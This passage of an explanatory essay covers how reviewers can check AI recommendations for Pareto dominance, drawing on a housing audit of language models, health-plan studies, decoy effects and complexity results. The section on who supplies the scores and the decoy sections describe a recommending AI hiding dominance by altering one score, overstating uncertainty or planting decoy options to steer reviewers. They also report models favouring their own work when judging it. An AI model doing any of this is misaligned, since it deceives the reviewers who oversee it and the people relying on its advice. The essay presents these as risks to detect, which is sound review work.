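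These remedies require more model calls. Scoring four options on six criteria takes four calls if the model scores all of an option's criteria at once, but 24 if it scores each criterion separately. Repeating each of those 24 calls with five orders of the score scale brings the total to 120.

### Screening with confidence intervals

A reviewer can also allow for errors by rejecting an option only when the evidence against it has some margin. Zhao and Eckman give a rule for options whose scores come from simulation. When lower scores are better, it has five steps:

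1. Simulate every option several times and average the results on each criterion.
2. Put an interval around each average, wide enough that all the intervals together contain all the true scores with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
3. Give the option under review the lower end of each of its intervals. These are its most favourable plausible scores.
4. Give each rival the upper end of each of its intervals. These are its least favourable plausible scores.
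5. Reject the option only if a rival still dominates it.

The rule guarantees at least a 95% probability that every truly non-dominated option survives. If every interval contains its true score, the rival's true scores are no worse than the ones in step 4, and the option's true scores are no better than the ones in step 3. A rival that dominates on those scores therefore also dominates on the true scores. The rule can wrongly reject an option only if at least one interval misses its true score, which happens at most 5% of the time.

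Zhao and Eckman also describe a weaker guarantee, under which each non-dominated option has at least a 95% chance of being kept, but the chance of keeping all of them may be lower. Under either guarantee, the rule may also keep some dominated options.

In simulation, ambulance plan A has a median response time of 8.0 minutes and a response time of 14 minutes in the worst district. Plan B's times are 7.5 and 13 minutes. This comparison leaves out cost.

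| Margin on median and worst district (min) | A's most favourable scores | B's least favourable scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 and ±0.4 | 7.8 and 13.6 | 7.7 and 13.4 | reject A |
| ±0.3 and ±0.6 | 7.7 and 13.4 | 7.8 and 13.6 | keep A |

The averages are the same in both rows, but with the wider intervals in the second row, the reviewer cannot rule out that A is as good as B. Interval widths shrink roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing the second row's intervals to match the first's would take about 2.25 times as many runs.

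Wider intervals also prevent some wrong rejections. Suppose A's true median is 7.4 minutes, slightly better than B's, but an unlucky set of runs put it at 8.0. With the narrow intervals, the reviewer would wrongly reject A. With a margin of ±0.6, the interval would include the true figure and the reviewer would keep A. But with the same margin, the reviewer would also keep A if its true median were 8.0 and B really did dominate it. The right width depends on which mistake is worse. A later review may still reject a dominated plan that the reviewer keeps, but a good plan that the reviewer rejects may not be considered again.

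Longer lists of options need wider intervals. With four independently simulated plans and two criteria, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.4% for the whole set to reach 95%. With 1,001 options, each needs about 99.997%.

Zhao and Eckman's experiment shows how cautious the rule can be. Their designs divided 20 waiting spaces among ten service points, and the two criteria were customers' average waiting time and servers' average idle time. Long simulations identified 72 non-dominated designs. The screening was repeated 1,000 times with 50 runs per design, and it never rejected any of the 72. But it kept about 740 designs on average, including roughly 670 of the 929 dominated ones, many of which were close to the frontier. In a case like this, a reviewer can trust a rejection but learns little from an option's survival.

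The guarantee covers random variation, not bias. Fifty calls to a biased model judge can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made the models' marks more stable but not more accurate. For a judged criterion, the spread between different judges better reflects the uncertainty, although it leaves out any error they share.

### Who supplies the scores

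If the system that recommends an option also scores that option and its rivals, it can hide dominance by changing one number. In the ambulance table, listing B's yearly cost as $2.05m instead of $1.9m would be enough, even if the other five scores for the two plans were correct. Overstating the uncertainty has a similar effect, because wide intervals make it harder to show that an option is dominated.

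A reviewer who can't check the whole table should start with the criteria on which the recommended option narrowly beats a rival. In the altered table, A beats B only on cost, so checking the two cost figures is enough to expose the problem. A rival that loses on four criteria could dominate only if the table were wrong about all four, so the reviewer can check it later.

Scores can favour the recommender's option without any intent to deceive. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether models judge their own work too generously even when a program can check each criterion. On a set of coding problems, GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. But GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that failed a test when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. The gap mostly remained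 for code of similar difficulty. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100. Not every model had this bias, and Llama 4 Maverick judged its own medical answers more harshly than others'.

These experiments tested models on text they had written, so the effect may differ for plans that a model recommends but didn't write. Still, they give a reviewer good reason to use an independent scorer. If the scorer doesn't know which option the system recommended, the recommendation can't bias the scores.

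Using other models as scorers helps only partly. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference, and that some models also favoured others from their own family. Hiding which model wrote an answer may do little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias. Independent judges can also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that a cheaper and faster type of judge was wrong in the same places as language models.

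Independent scoring also doesn't help when the definition of a criterion already contains a debatable tradeoff. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes a system that searches medical literature and uses Pareto dominance to select claims by relevance, quality of method and support in other studies, all of which it scores itself. Its relevance score for a paper is based 75% on how similar the abstract is to the case and 25% on how similar the title is, with a 15% bonus if the paper is at most five years old.

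Suppose an older paper scores 0.80 for its abstract and 0.40 for its title, while a newer one scores 0.72 and 0.32. The older paper matches the case better on both measures but has a lower relevance score, 0.70 compared with 0.713. An independent scorer who applied the same formula would get the same result. To see the tradeoff, a reviewer has to check the formula and list textual similarity and age as separate criteria.

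## How often recommendations are dominated, and whether reviewers notice

To measure how often AI recommendations fail a dominance check, a researcher needs a complete list of options and scores that leave little room for judgement. Rental flats work well because listings give the rent and number of bedrooms, and software can calculate the commute. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, used rental flats to audit three language models in September 2026.

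### The housing audit

Lo invented 150 renters, each with a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms, a longest acceptable commute and a stated priority (rent, commute or location). For each renter, Lo put together 120 real New York listings from a dataset of 3,885. Forty met all the renter's requirements, and the other 80 each broke exactly one, for example by costing 5–20% too much. The model saw one line per listing, with the address, ZIP code, rent, bedrooms and commute, and had to pick the best five.

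A pick counted as dominated if a qualifying listing in the same pool was at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms, and better on at least one of them. Lo calls this strict dominance, although it requires only one strict gain. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three models. The last column compares the median rent of the qualifying picks with that of the five listings that best fit the renter's stated priority.

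| Method | Dominated picks | Picks that broke a requirement | Monthly rent above the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 39.0% | 1.8% | $498 |
| Request to check every requirement first | 39.1% | 1.6% | $506 |
| Code removes unsuitable listings first | 34.8% | 0% | $467 |
| Five listings at random | 55.1% | 66.6% | $261 |

Given a direct request, the model met the renter's requirements almost every time, yet about two in five of its picks were dominated. Lo compared each dominated pick with the best listing that dominated it, which was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work. Other dominating listings may have had smaller advantages.

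Lo drew the random picks from all 120 listings. Drawing only from the 40 qualifying listings would have given nearly the same dominance rate, because on average 18.1 of the 40 were non-dominated, leaving 55% dominated. The model therefore avoided dominated listings better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Using code to remove unsuitable listings helped little because the model rarely chose them anyway. Most failures came from how it ranked suitable listings, and a program can catch these too. Checking five picks against the other 39 qualifying listings takes 195 comparisons of three numbers each, and Lo recommends running this check before the user sees an answer.

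In the last column, the model's picks cost more than random ones, but they also had shorter commutes. They were 4 minutes closer to work than the best five, while random picks were about 10 minutes farther away. Whether that trade was a mistake depends on how much a minute is worth to the renter, which we don't need to know to calculate the dominance rate.

To vary who was asking, Lo also signed some requests with names that Americans tend to associate with Black or white people and mentioned a housing voucher in others. Neither change detectably affected the dominance rate, but the estimates were only precise to about 15 percentage points either way, so Lo could have missed a small difference.

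### Other models and longer lists

Lo gave 60 of the renters to two more expensive models as well.

| Model | Dominated picks | Picks that broke a requirement | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.6% | 1.7% | $0.001 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.4% | 1.5% | $0.015 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.3% | 1.6% | $0.045 |

Claude Opus 5 did better than both OpenAI models by more than chance would explain. But about a third of its picks were still dominated, and each call cost 45 times as much as a call to Luna.

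Lo tested whether unclear priorities could explain the models' poor picks by keeping the renter and the list fixed and changing one sentence. When the renter put rent first instead of commute, Luna's median recommended rent fell by $646 a month and the median commute rose by 12.3 minutes, so the model did respond to the stated priority. But its picks still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest qualifying listings.

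Lo then replaced the general preference with an exact rule to minimise rent and use commute only to break ties within $50. The picks barely changed, and the results ruled out an improvement of more than $50 a month. Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly.

The length of the list did matter. In another experiment, Lo gave Luna only suitable listings and the exact rule, and varied the number of listings. The last column below shows the chance that five random picks would include the cheapest listing.

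| Listings shown | Answers that included the cheapest | Monthly rent above the best five | Chance for random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | $111 | 50% |
| 20 | 72.4% | $356 | 25% |
| 40 | 57.1% | $465 | 12.5% |
| 80 | 53.5% | $419 | 6.25% |

Luna found the cheapest listing far more often than chance at every length, but with 80 listings it missed it almost half the time. Some of those misses may have followed the rule, since a longer list is more likely to contain flats within $50 of the cheapest that have shorter commutes. But ties within $50 can't explain a gap of $419. Lo doesn't claim to know the cause. The model might lose track of a long list, compare numbers unreliably, favour listings in certain positions, or rank the listings correctly and then write out the wrong ones.

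These last two experiments measured excess rent rather than dominance, and a pick can be too expensive for a renter who puts rent first even if no other option dominates it. The results still matter for review because a recommender that has considered more alternatives may seem more trustworthy, but Luna followed its instructions less well when it had more to consider.

### How the pool affects the rate

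The dominance rate depends heavily on which listings the model sees. Lo varied the size of the pool and the share of unsuitable listings, using Luna and 80 of the renters.

| Listings shown | Qualifying listings | Dominated picks | Monthly rent above the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | about 89 | 51.1% | $551 |
| 120 | about 60 | 48.5% | $561 |
| 120 | 40 | 39.2% | $564 |
| 60 | 30 | 28.0% | $547 |
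| 60 | 20 | 17.6% | $518 |

The way Lo built the pools probably explains most of this. The main pools contained every non-dominated listing that met the renter's requirements, about 18 on average. If the other pools followed the same design, the rest of their qualifying listings were dominated. That would be about 80% of the qualifying listings in a pool with 89 of them, and about 40% in a pool with 30. Luna's rates of 51.1% and 28.0% are both roughly two thirds of those figures, so it may have been about equally good at avoiding dominated listings in both cases, while the number of dominated listings changed.

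A dominance rate therefore means little without a description of the option set. The full dataset contained about 606 qualifying listings per renter, of which 97% were dominated, so a model that had to search all of it could do considerably worse than 39%. Checking the same picks against the full dataset would reveal no further failures, however, because every dominated qualifying listing is dominated by a listing on the frontier, and the main pools already contained the whole frontier.

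The audit is also a preprint by a single author. Lo wrote down the analysis plan in a dated manuscript before the main run but never registered it, and later withdrew an early conclusion, that the models ignored stated priorities, because it compared different renters against different benchmarks. The dominance rates for renters who put rent, location or commute first were 39%, 40% and 31% respectively, which average about 37% and so don't match the reported overall rate of 39.0%. Failed calls can't have distorted the main result much, because even on the worst assumptions about them, the rate would lie between 37.8% and 41.0%.

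Lo's pools contained two unsuitable listings for every suitable one, so they were a stress test rather than a sample of what a housing site would return. The audit also gave each model a fixed list, while a commercial assistant has to find listings first. The median rent was 1.76 times what recent unsubsidised tenants in New York typically pay, so the $900 difference may be smaller in cheaper parts of the market.

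### Whether "dominated" is the right word

Lo compared flats on three criteria, but renters care about many more. The comparison left out floor area, which was missing from 39% of records, and the data did not cover light, the condition of the building or the quality of the landlord.

These omissions could matter a great deal. In the full dataset, only 8 of 1,620 one-bedroom flats were non-dominated on rent and commute to Midtown Manhattan. Some of the extra rent on the other 1,612 probably pays for things the data left out, because otherwise almost everyone who rented one of those flats would be making a mistake.

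That doesn't fully justify the recommendations, because the models had no data on floor area or condition either, so they can't have recommended a flat for being large or well kept. They did have the address, though, and may have favoured certain neighbourhoods. Their picks were in areas with a median household income of about $158,000, compared with about $82,000 for the typical New York area, but that may only reflect the expensive listings in the dataset.

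Lo's comparison left out neighbourhood, the most important criterion for renters who put location first. If good neighbourhoods explained most of the dominated picks, those renters should have received many more dominated picks than renters who put rent first. The rates were almost the same, 40% and 39%. This is weak evidence, since the two groups also differed in budget and workplace, but it suggests that neighbourhood isn't the whole explanation.

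"Dominated on rent, commute and bedrooms" is more accurate than "dominated". A reviewer who finds such a pick can ask what the renter would get for another $900 a month, and the recommender should have an answer. Lo similarly describes these picks as hard to justify on the stated criteria. Lo also calls dominance a necessary but not sufficient sign of a mistake, but it isn't necessary, because a non-dominated flat with a short commute and a very high rent is still a mistake for someone who asked for the lowest rent.

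### Employees choosing health plans

A renter who receives five addresses can't see a better listing the model left out, and a reviewer who has the whole list might still overlook it. The closest evidence on this comes from studies of people choosing their own health insurance.

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2015), in *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?*, studied 23,894 employees of a large US firm who were choosing cover for one person. Employees could build 48 different plans by combining four deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes), three limits on further spending, two cost-sharing rates and two sets of fees for seeing a doctor. All the plans came from the same insurer and covered the same care, so they differed only in how much employees paid and when.

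In one pair of plans, reducing the deductible from $1,000 to $500 added $638 to the yearly premium. An employee who chose the lower deductible would lose $638 in a year without care, and would still lose $138 in a year with enough care to use up the full $1,000 deductible. The higher-deductible plan dominates in every state, so no belief about future illness or degree of caution can justify the lower deductible on financial grounds. Of the 36 plans with deductibles below $1,000, 35 were dominated in the same way.

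Tax narrows the difference because employees pay premiums out of untaxed income. At the average rate of 19%, the extra $638 costs about $517 after tax, which is still more than $500. Thirty of the plans remained dominated after this adjustment.

Even so, 61% of the employees chose a dominated plan, or 55% after allowing for each person's tax rate. Inertia can't explain this, because the firm put existing members who made no choice into a plan that wasn't dominated. In the version published in 2017, Bhargava and colleagues estimated the excess spending at 24% of the chosen plans' premiums. Lower earners chose dominated plans more often, with a gap of 24 to 30 percentage points between the lowest and highest earners. Older employees and those with chronic illnesses were also more likely to choose them.

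"Dominated" fits better here than in the housing audit, because the plans had no hidden differences in quality. Some employees may still have chosen a dominated plan willingly, paying more to avoid unpredictable bills. But employees who chose the $500 deductible paid an extra $625 on average to avoid costs that were expected to be $230 and could not exceed $500. Bhargava and colleagues can't rule out this motive, but they doubt that it explains many of the choices, since most employees had other ways to spread the cost.

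Other firms offer dominated plans too. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) estimated that at roughly half of US employers offering both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan, the high-deductible plan dominated the other across a wide range of medical needs. They suggest this happens because people who expect to need care prefer low deductibles, so the low-deductible plan has costlier members. If the employer passes that extra cost on through premiums, the price gap between the plans can grow larger than the difference in cover.

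### Simpler menus and clearer comparisons

Forty-eight plans are a lot to compare, so Bhargava and colleagues also ran online experiments in which thousands of people chose from much simpler hypothetical menus. In the first, they varied the number of plans, how easily people could compare them, and whether the menu presented premiums and deductibles consistently. Simplifying the menu helped only modestly. Even with just four plans that differed only in price and deductible, most people failed to spot the dominated ones.

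The second experiment tested whether people lacked motivation or knowledge. Telling them how much money was at stake made very little difference. Most didn't understand terms such as "deductible", and those who understood least made the worst choices. Tools that taught people about insurance while they were choosing substantially improved their choices. But even with the most intensive help, nearly 30% chose a dominated plan.

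A third experiment changed the relative prices of the plans and asked people about their health. People who considered themselves less healthy were far more likely to choose generous cover, even when its price made it dominated. They seemed to match a plan's generosity to their health without adding up what each plan would cost. If an AI system recommended a dominated low-deductible plan for a patient with diabetes, a reviewer who thinks this way could easily approve it because it sounds right, without working out the totals.

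People can choose poorly even between two options. Business Insurance (2020) reports on a study at a large university in the US Midwest, where 2,300 employees chose between two plans that were identical except for their costs. The plan with the lower premium would have left 97% of them better off, but 23% chose the plan with the higher premium. That plan wasn't strictly dominated, because it suited the remaining 3%, and some of the 23% may have had good reason to worry about a year of high costs.

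People may not use a decision tool they are offered. Brooks and Hamman (2018), in *Suboptimal Decision Making in Health Plan Choices*, examined public employees' choices over four years in which the menu changed to include high-deductible plans that financially dominated others with the same insurers and doctors. In a similar setting, *Suboptimal Employee Health Plan Choices* found that only 27% of employees used the decision tool, and that using it didn't predict choosing the dominant plan. This is compatible with the online experiments, which tested tools designed to teach. The employees also chose whether to use the tool, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways. *Suboptimal Employee Health Plan Choices* suggests removing dominated plans from the menu or enrolling people in the best plan by default.

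People who miss dominance in one decision may also pass up gains in others. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) found that employees who chose a dominated health plan were 29% more likely to forgo their employer's matching pension contributions. Those who did both lost an average of more than $7,000 in retirement savings over four years, assuming they would have put the money saved on insurance into their pensions. An organisation that relies on users to catch dominated recommendations may therefore leave some of them paying repeatedly for such mistakes.

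All these people were choosing for themselves, and nobody had told them that some options might be dominated. A reviewer who is looking for a dominating alternative has an easier task. But the experiments suggest that people can miss one even in a short, tidy list.

### Plain and disguised dominance

People rarely choose a dominated option when they can see that it is dominated. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how much this depends on presentation in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). They asked people to choose between two lotteries in which the colour of a randomly drawn marble decided the payoff.

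| Marble | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| White (90%) | $0 | $0 |
| Red (6%) | win $45 | win $45 |
| Green (1%) | win $30 | win $45 |
| Blue (1%) | lose $15 | lose $10 |
| Yellow (2%) | lose $15 | lose $15 |

The second lottery is at least as good for every colour and better for green and blue. Everyone chose it.

Tversky and Kahneman then gave another group the same lotteries in a shorter form, merging colors that had the same payoff. In the first lottery, blue and yellow both lose $15, so they became a single 3% chance of losing $15. In the second, red and green both win $45, so they became a 7% chance of winning $45.

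| Marble | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90%: $0 | 90%: $0 |
| Red | 6%: win $45 | 7%: win $45 |
| Green | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $10 |
| Yellow | 3%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |

The chance of each payoff is the same as before, but now 58% chose the first lottery. The rows no longer match, because a green marble wins $30 in one lottery and loses $10 in the other. The first lottery also has two winning colours and one losing colour, while the second has one winning and two losing.

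Dividing a choice into parts can also hide dominance. In an earlier paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two decisions together. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In total, 73% of people took the certain gain and gambled on the loss.

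When the payoffs are added together, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whether the person wins or loses. Only 3% chose it. When another group saw the two combinations already added up, everyone preferred the opposite pair.

These results help to explain the health-plan choices. An employee who sees the $638 premium difference as $53 a month has to multiply by twelve before comparing it with a $500 deductible. A recommender can also hide dominance, deliberately or not, by quoting a monthly cost for one option and a yearly cost for another, or by grouping districts differently in two ambulance plans. The reviewer should put every option into one table with the same units and categories before looking for dominance. If several recommendations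 will take effect together, the reviewer should compare the combinations too, because approving recommendations one at a time could mean accepting a dominated package.

### Dominated options as decoys

A dominated option can influence even a reviewer who would never choose it. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this influence, known as the attraction effect, in 1982. Researchers call the dominated option a decoy. The effect violates regularity, the principle that adding an option to a menu can't make people more likely to choose one that was already there.

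An AI system could steer the ambulance service toward plan B by using plan A as a decoy. It would recommend B and list A and D as the alternatives. B would pass the dominance check and every score in the table could be correct, but the reviewer might still favour B only because it beats A on every criterion.

Earlier, a manager's choice shifted from D to B because she ranked the plans on each criterion and the decoy, A, changed the ranks. Basu Mallik and colleagues show that their other model of choice can produce the same reversal only if the decoy changes which criteria the person considers. Writing down the criteria before seeing the options would prevent a reversal caused by a change in criteria, but not one caused by a change in ranks. Removing dominated options from the whole list prevents both, because the decoy is gone before the reviewer compares the rest. A reviewer who checks only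 whether anything dominates the recommended option leaves the decoy in place.

Removing dominated options doesn't stop every form of steering. Itamar Simonson's 1989 article on choice based on reasons also covers the compromise effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when adding a more extreme one makes it look moderate. Suppose the system is steering the service toward D and adds plan H, with a median response of 10.5 minutes, a worst-district response of 9 minutes and a yearly cost of $2.6m. Nothing dominates H, because it has the best worst-district time. But D now lies between B and H on all three criteria and may look like a sensible compromise. One remedy is to compare D with B alone and see whether the service still prefers D.

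Researchers disagree about how often the decoy effect occurs outside the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it appears mainly when people compare options described by numbers, and tends to vanish when they see pictures or try the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also failed to find it in most of their attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect needs certain conditions, for example that people notice the decoy is dominated and don't already strongly prefer one of the other two options.

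The dispute is less reassuring for dominance screening than it sounds, because reviewers usually work from a table of numbers, where the decoy effect is best established. The table also makes it easy to see that the decoy is worse, and the reviewer may not have decided how to trade one value against another.

### Decoys and language models

A decoy could also influence a model, whether it is making the recommendation or reviewing it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites work by Itzhak and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions showed the decoy effect, and compares this with shifts of 20–30% in human choices. It lists the effect among several weaknesses that sellers could exploit when AI agents shop for people. A seller could list an overpriced version of a product next to the one it wants to sell. The agent would then recommend the product the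 seller wants to sell, and the recommendation could pass the check because the decoy doesn't dominate that product.

*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) tests for this by giving a model two options, adding a third that should be irrelevant, and comparing the choices. A reviewer can adapt the method to a real recommendation by running it with two decoys. In the ambulance example, the first could be plan A, which only B dominates. The second could be a plan with a median of 9.5 minutes, a worst-district time of 12 minutes and a cost of $2.3m, which only D dominates. If the model favours B with the first decoy and D with the second, the decoys are affecting its choice.

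One such change proves little, because a model may give different answers to the same question. The reviewer needs to repeat each version and should decide in advance how large a difference would count. Otherwise, the reviewer could easily try many decoys and report only the ones that worked. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) pre-registers its test of whether the choices of a decision model called Jev depend on which other options are present.

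The order of the options also has to vary. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* cites a benchmark in which AI shopping agents chose products from the top half of the list 77% of the time. Adding a decoy above plan D pushes D down the list, so if the order isn't shuffled, a reviewer could mistake an effect of D's position for an effect of the decoy.

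## Why showing that nothing better exists costs more

Lo could get an exact count of dominated picks because each renter's pool held only 120 listings. Many decisions have no such list, because each option is a combination of smaller choices. A reviewer can still reject a recommendation by finding one alternative that dominates it. *Certification*, which means showing that no option in the whole set dominates the recommended one, can take far more work.

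### Three sizes of check

Checking whether one option dominates another on k criteria takes at most k comparisons of two numbers. Checking an option against a list of n others takes at most n × k comparisons. When options are built from many parts, n becomes very large.

Suppose the ambulance service has 10 identical vehicles and 40 sites, with at most one vehicle per site. There are 40!/(10! × 30!) = 847,660,528 possible plans.

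| Check | Comparisons | With three criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One alternative | k | 3 |
| A list of 100 alternatives | 100 × k | 300 |
| Every way to place 10 vehicles at 40 sites | 847,660,528 × k | about 2.5 billion |

A computer can make 2.5 billion comparisons in seconds, but only after the plans have been scored. If scoring each plan takes a one-second simulation, scoring all of them on one machine takes about 27 years. With 20 vehicles and 80 sites, there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ plans, and scoring them would take 112 years even at a billion plans a second.

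A good method might rule out most plans without scoring them. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, addresses whether any method can always avoid a nearly full search.

### Short proofs of "no" and long proofs of "yes"

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A table of 40 sites and the travel times between them is a short description, even though it allows 847 million plans.

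The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. "Does some plan dominate B?" is in NP if scoring a plan is fast, because the dominating plan is itself the proof. The class *coNP* contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is B Pareto-optimal?" is in coNP, because a dominating plan is a short proof that B isn't. If B is Pareto-optimal, checking every other plan would prove it, but that proof is very long, and nobody knows a short one that works in general.

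There is also reason to think that none exists. A question is *coNP-complete* if it is in coNP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other question in coNP. De Keijzer (2018), in *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems*, proved that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a division of indivisible items among people is Pareto-optimal when each person values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. If every "yes" to a coNP-complete question had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most computer scientists doubt that they are the same, but nobody has proved that they differ.

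### From Subset Sum to Pareto-optimality

Proofs of this kind work by *reduction*, which turns every case of a problem already known to be hard into a case of the new problem. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too. *Fair Division with Two-Sided Preferences* (Igarashi, Kawase and colleagues, 2022) starts from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of positive whole numbers add up exactly to a target. Subset Sum is NP-complete, which means for the class NP what coNP-complete means for coNP.

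Their setting is a sports league that assigns players to teams. Each team wants the highest total skill, and each player prefers one of the teams. Take the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 12 and the target 19. The reduction produces eight players:

| Skill | Current team | Preferred team |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 9 and 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 19 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

Team 1 has a total skill of 32 and team 2 has 19. The two teams' totals and the eight players' preferences give ten criteria. To dominate this assignment, another one has to meet three conditions:

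1. The players with a skill of 0 stay where they are, because moving would make them worse off.
2. The player with a skill of 19 moves to team 1. Otherwise anyone who left team 1 would lower its total, with nobody arriving to make up for it.
3. The players who go the other way have a combined skill of exactly 19. If it were lower, team 2 would lose, and if it were higher, team 1 would.

Since 7 + 12 = 19, the league can swap those two players for the one with 19. Both totals stay the same and three players are happier, so the original assignment was dominated.

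If the target and that player's skill both change to 18, the assignment is Pareto-optimal, because none of the 15 possible groups from team 1 has a total of 18. Their totals are 4, 7, 9, 11, 12, 13, 16, 19, 20, 21, 23, 25, 28 and 32, with 16 occurring twice. Proving this meant listing every group. If team 1 had 40 players, the list would contain about 1.1 trillion groups.

A fast method for certifying assignments would therefore also solve Subset Sum. This holds even in a very simple case, with two teams of equal size that value every player identically.

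Small changes are much easier to check. Igarashi and colleagues point out that a program can quickly try every exchange of one player for another. In the example with a target of 19, none of the 16 possible exchanges between the teams is an improvement, and neither is moving a single player. The only improvement moves three players at once, so an option can be dominated even if none of the small changes a reviewer tries improves it.

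### Reallocation and several criteria

Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*, study people who already own objects and might all gain by trading. They give an example with three people and five objects:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
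| Person 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

At first, person 1 has objects 2 and 4, person 2 has object 1, and person 3 has objects 3 and 5. They value their bundles at 10, 10 and 6. If person 1 instead gets object 1, person 2 gets objects 2, 3 and 5, and person 3 gets object 4, the values become 16, 11 and 6, so the first division was dominated.

The new division is Pareto-optimal, and proving it doesn't require checking all 243 divisions. Person 1 can't reach 16 without object 1. Of the four other objects, person 2 needs at least three to reach 11, and needs all four to do better. That leaves person 3 with at most one object, worth at most 6, so nobody can gain without someone else losing. Individual cases often have short proofs like this, but the hardness results imply that nobody should expect a fast method that settles every case.

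Aziz and colleagues show that the check for two people is weakly coNP-complete, meaning it is hard only when the values are very large numbers. The same is true of Subset Sum. If 40 players each have a skill of at most 100, there are at most 4,000 possible totals. A program can add one player at a time and keep a list of the totals possible so far, which takes about 160,000 steps instead of a trillion. When the number of people is unlimited, the check remains hard even with small values, and even if each person starts with only two objects.

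Their paper also applies to replacing a rejected recommendation. A finite option set always contains a non-dominated option that dominates the rejected one, but finding it is at least as hard as certifying that an option is non-dominated. If a fast method could find a Pareto-optimal division that left nobody worse off, a reviewer could use it to check any division. If nobody gained, the original was already Pareto-optimal.

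These results treat each person's satisfaction as a criterion. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *Simultaneously Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions*, consider items that have a separate value on each of several criteria, such as a server's memory and processing speed. One version of their problem adds up each criterion across everyone, so two criteria give two totals. The check is easy with one criterion, because a reviewer only has to see whether each item went to the person who gets the most from it, but it is coNP-complete with two criteria, even for two people.

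Another version scores each criterion by the person who does worst on it, like the response time in the worst district. This check is also coNP-complete with two people and two criteria. If there can be many people, it stays hard even when every item is worth 0 or 1 on each criterion.

### Easy cases

A hardness result is about the worst cases in a family of problems. It doesn't show that the ambulance service's own problem is hard, and it doesn't apply to a list of four plans.

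Restricting the problem can make it easy to check whether an allocation is Pareto-optimal. In *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Bu and Tao (2026) review results for different numbers of values that people can assign to items. A fast method exists when there are only two values, such as 1 for "useful" and 0 for "not useful", but the check is coNP-complete when there are three.

Another easy case is when each person receives only one thing, such as one shift per paramedic. Any improvement must then include a chain of moves in which each person takes a shift they like at least as much as their own and someone takes one they like more. A program can look for these chains quickly. *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026) describes a similar check, which tries, for each person in turn, to build an assignment in which that person gains and nobody else loses. If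 every attempt fails, the current assignment is Pareto-optimal.

The frontier may also be small enough to list in practice. *Parameterized Algorithms for Computing Pareto Sets* (2025) notes that, for almost every type of problem with several objectives, the frontier can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but that researchers have often found it to be small. If software can list the whole frontier, certifying a recommended option only requires checking whether it is on the list.

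Producing a Pareto-optimal option can be easier than checking whether a given option is Pareto-optimal. In *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010) consider people who must divide into groups and who like or dislike each other to varying degrees. One person forms a group with everyone they like, someone who is left over does the same with the remaining people, and so on. If nobody is indifferent about anyone, any different division would make at least one of the choosers worse off, so the result is Pareto-optimal. But if we don't know how a division was made, checking whether it is Pareto-optimal is coNP-complete.

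Leike's principle that checking is easier than producing therefore fails here, so a reviewer has good reason to ask how a system arrived at its recommendation, because some procedures guarantee a non-dominated result. Such a result can still be unfair. For example, if everyone always wants more, giving every object to one person is Pareto-optimal.

### Certifying with a weighted sum

One such procedure is to choose the option with the best weighted total. If a minute of median response time counts as $100,000 and a minute in the worst district as $150,000, Plan B's total is $750,000 + $1,950,000 + $1,900,000 = $4.6m. Any plan that dominated B would have a lower total, so if software proves that no plan has a total below $4.6m, nothing dominates B.

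The reviewer doesn't have to agree with these weights. They only serve to prove that B is non-dominated, and any positive weights under which B scores best will do that. Someone who values a minute very differently can accept the proof and still prefer plan D.

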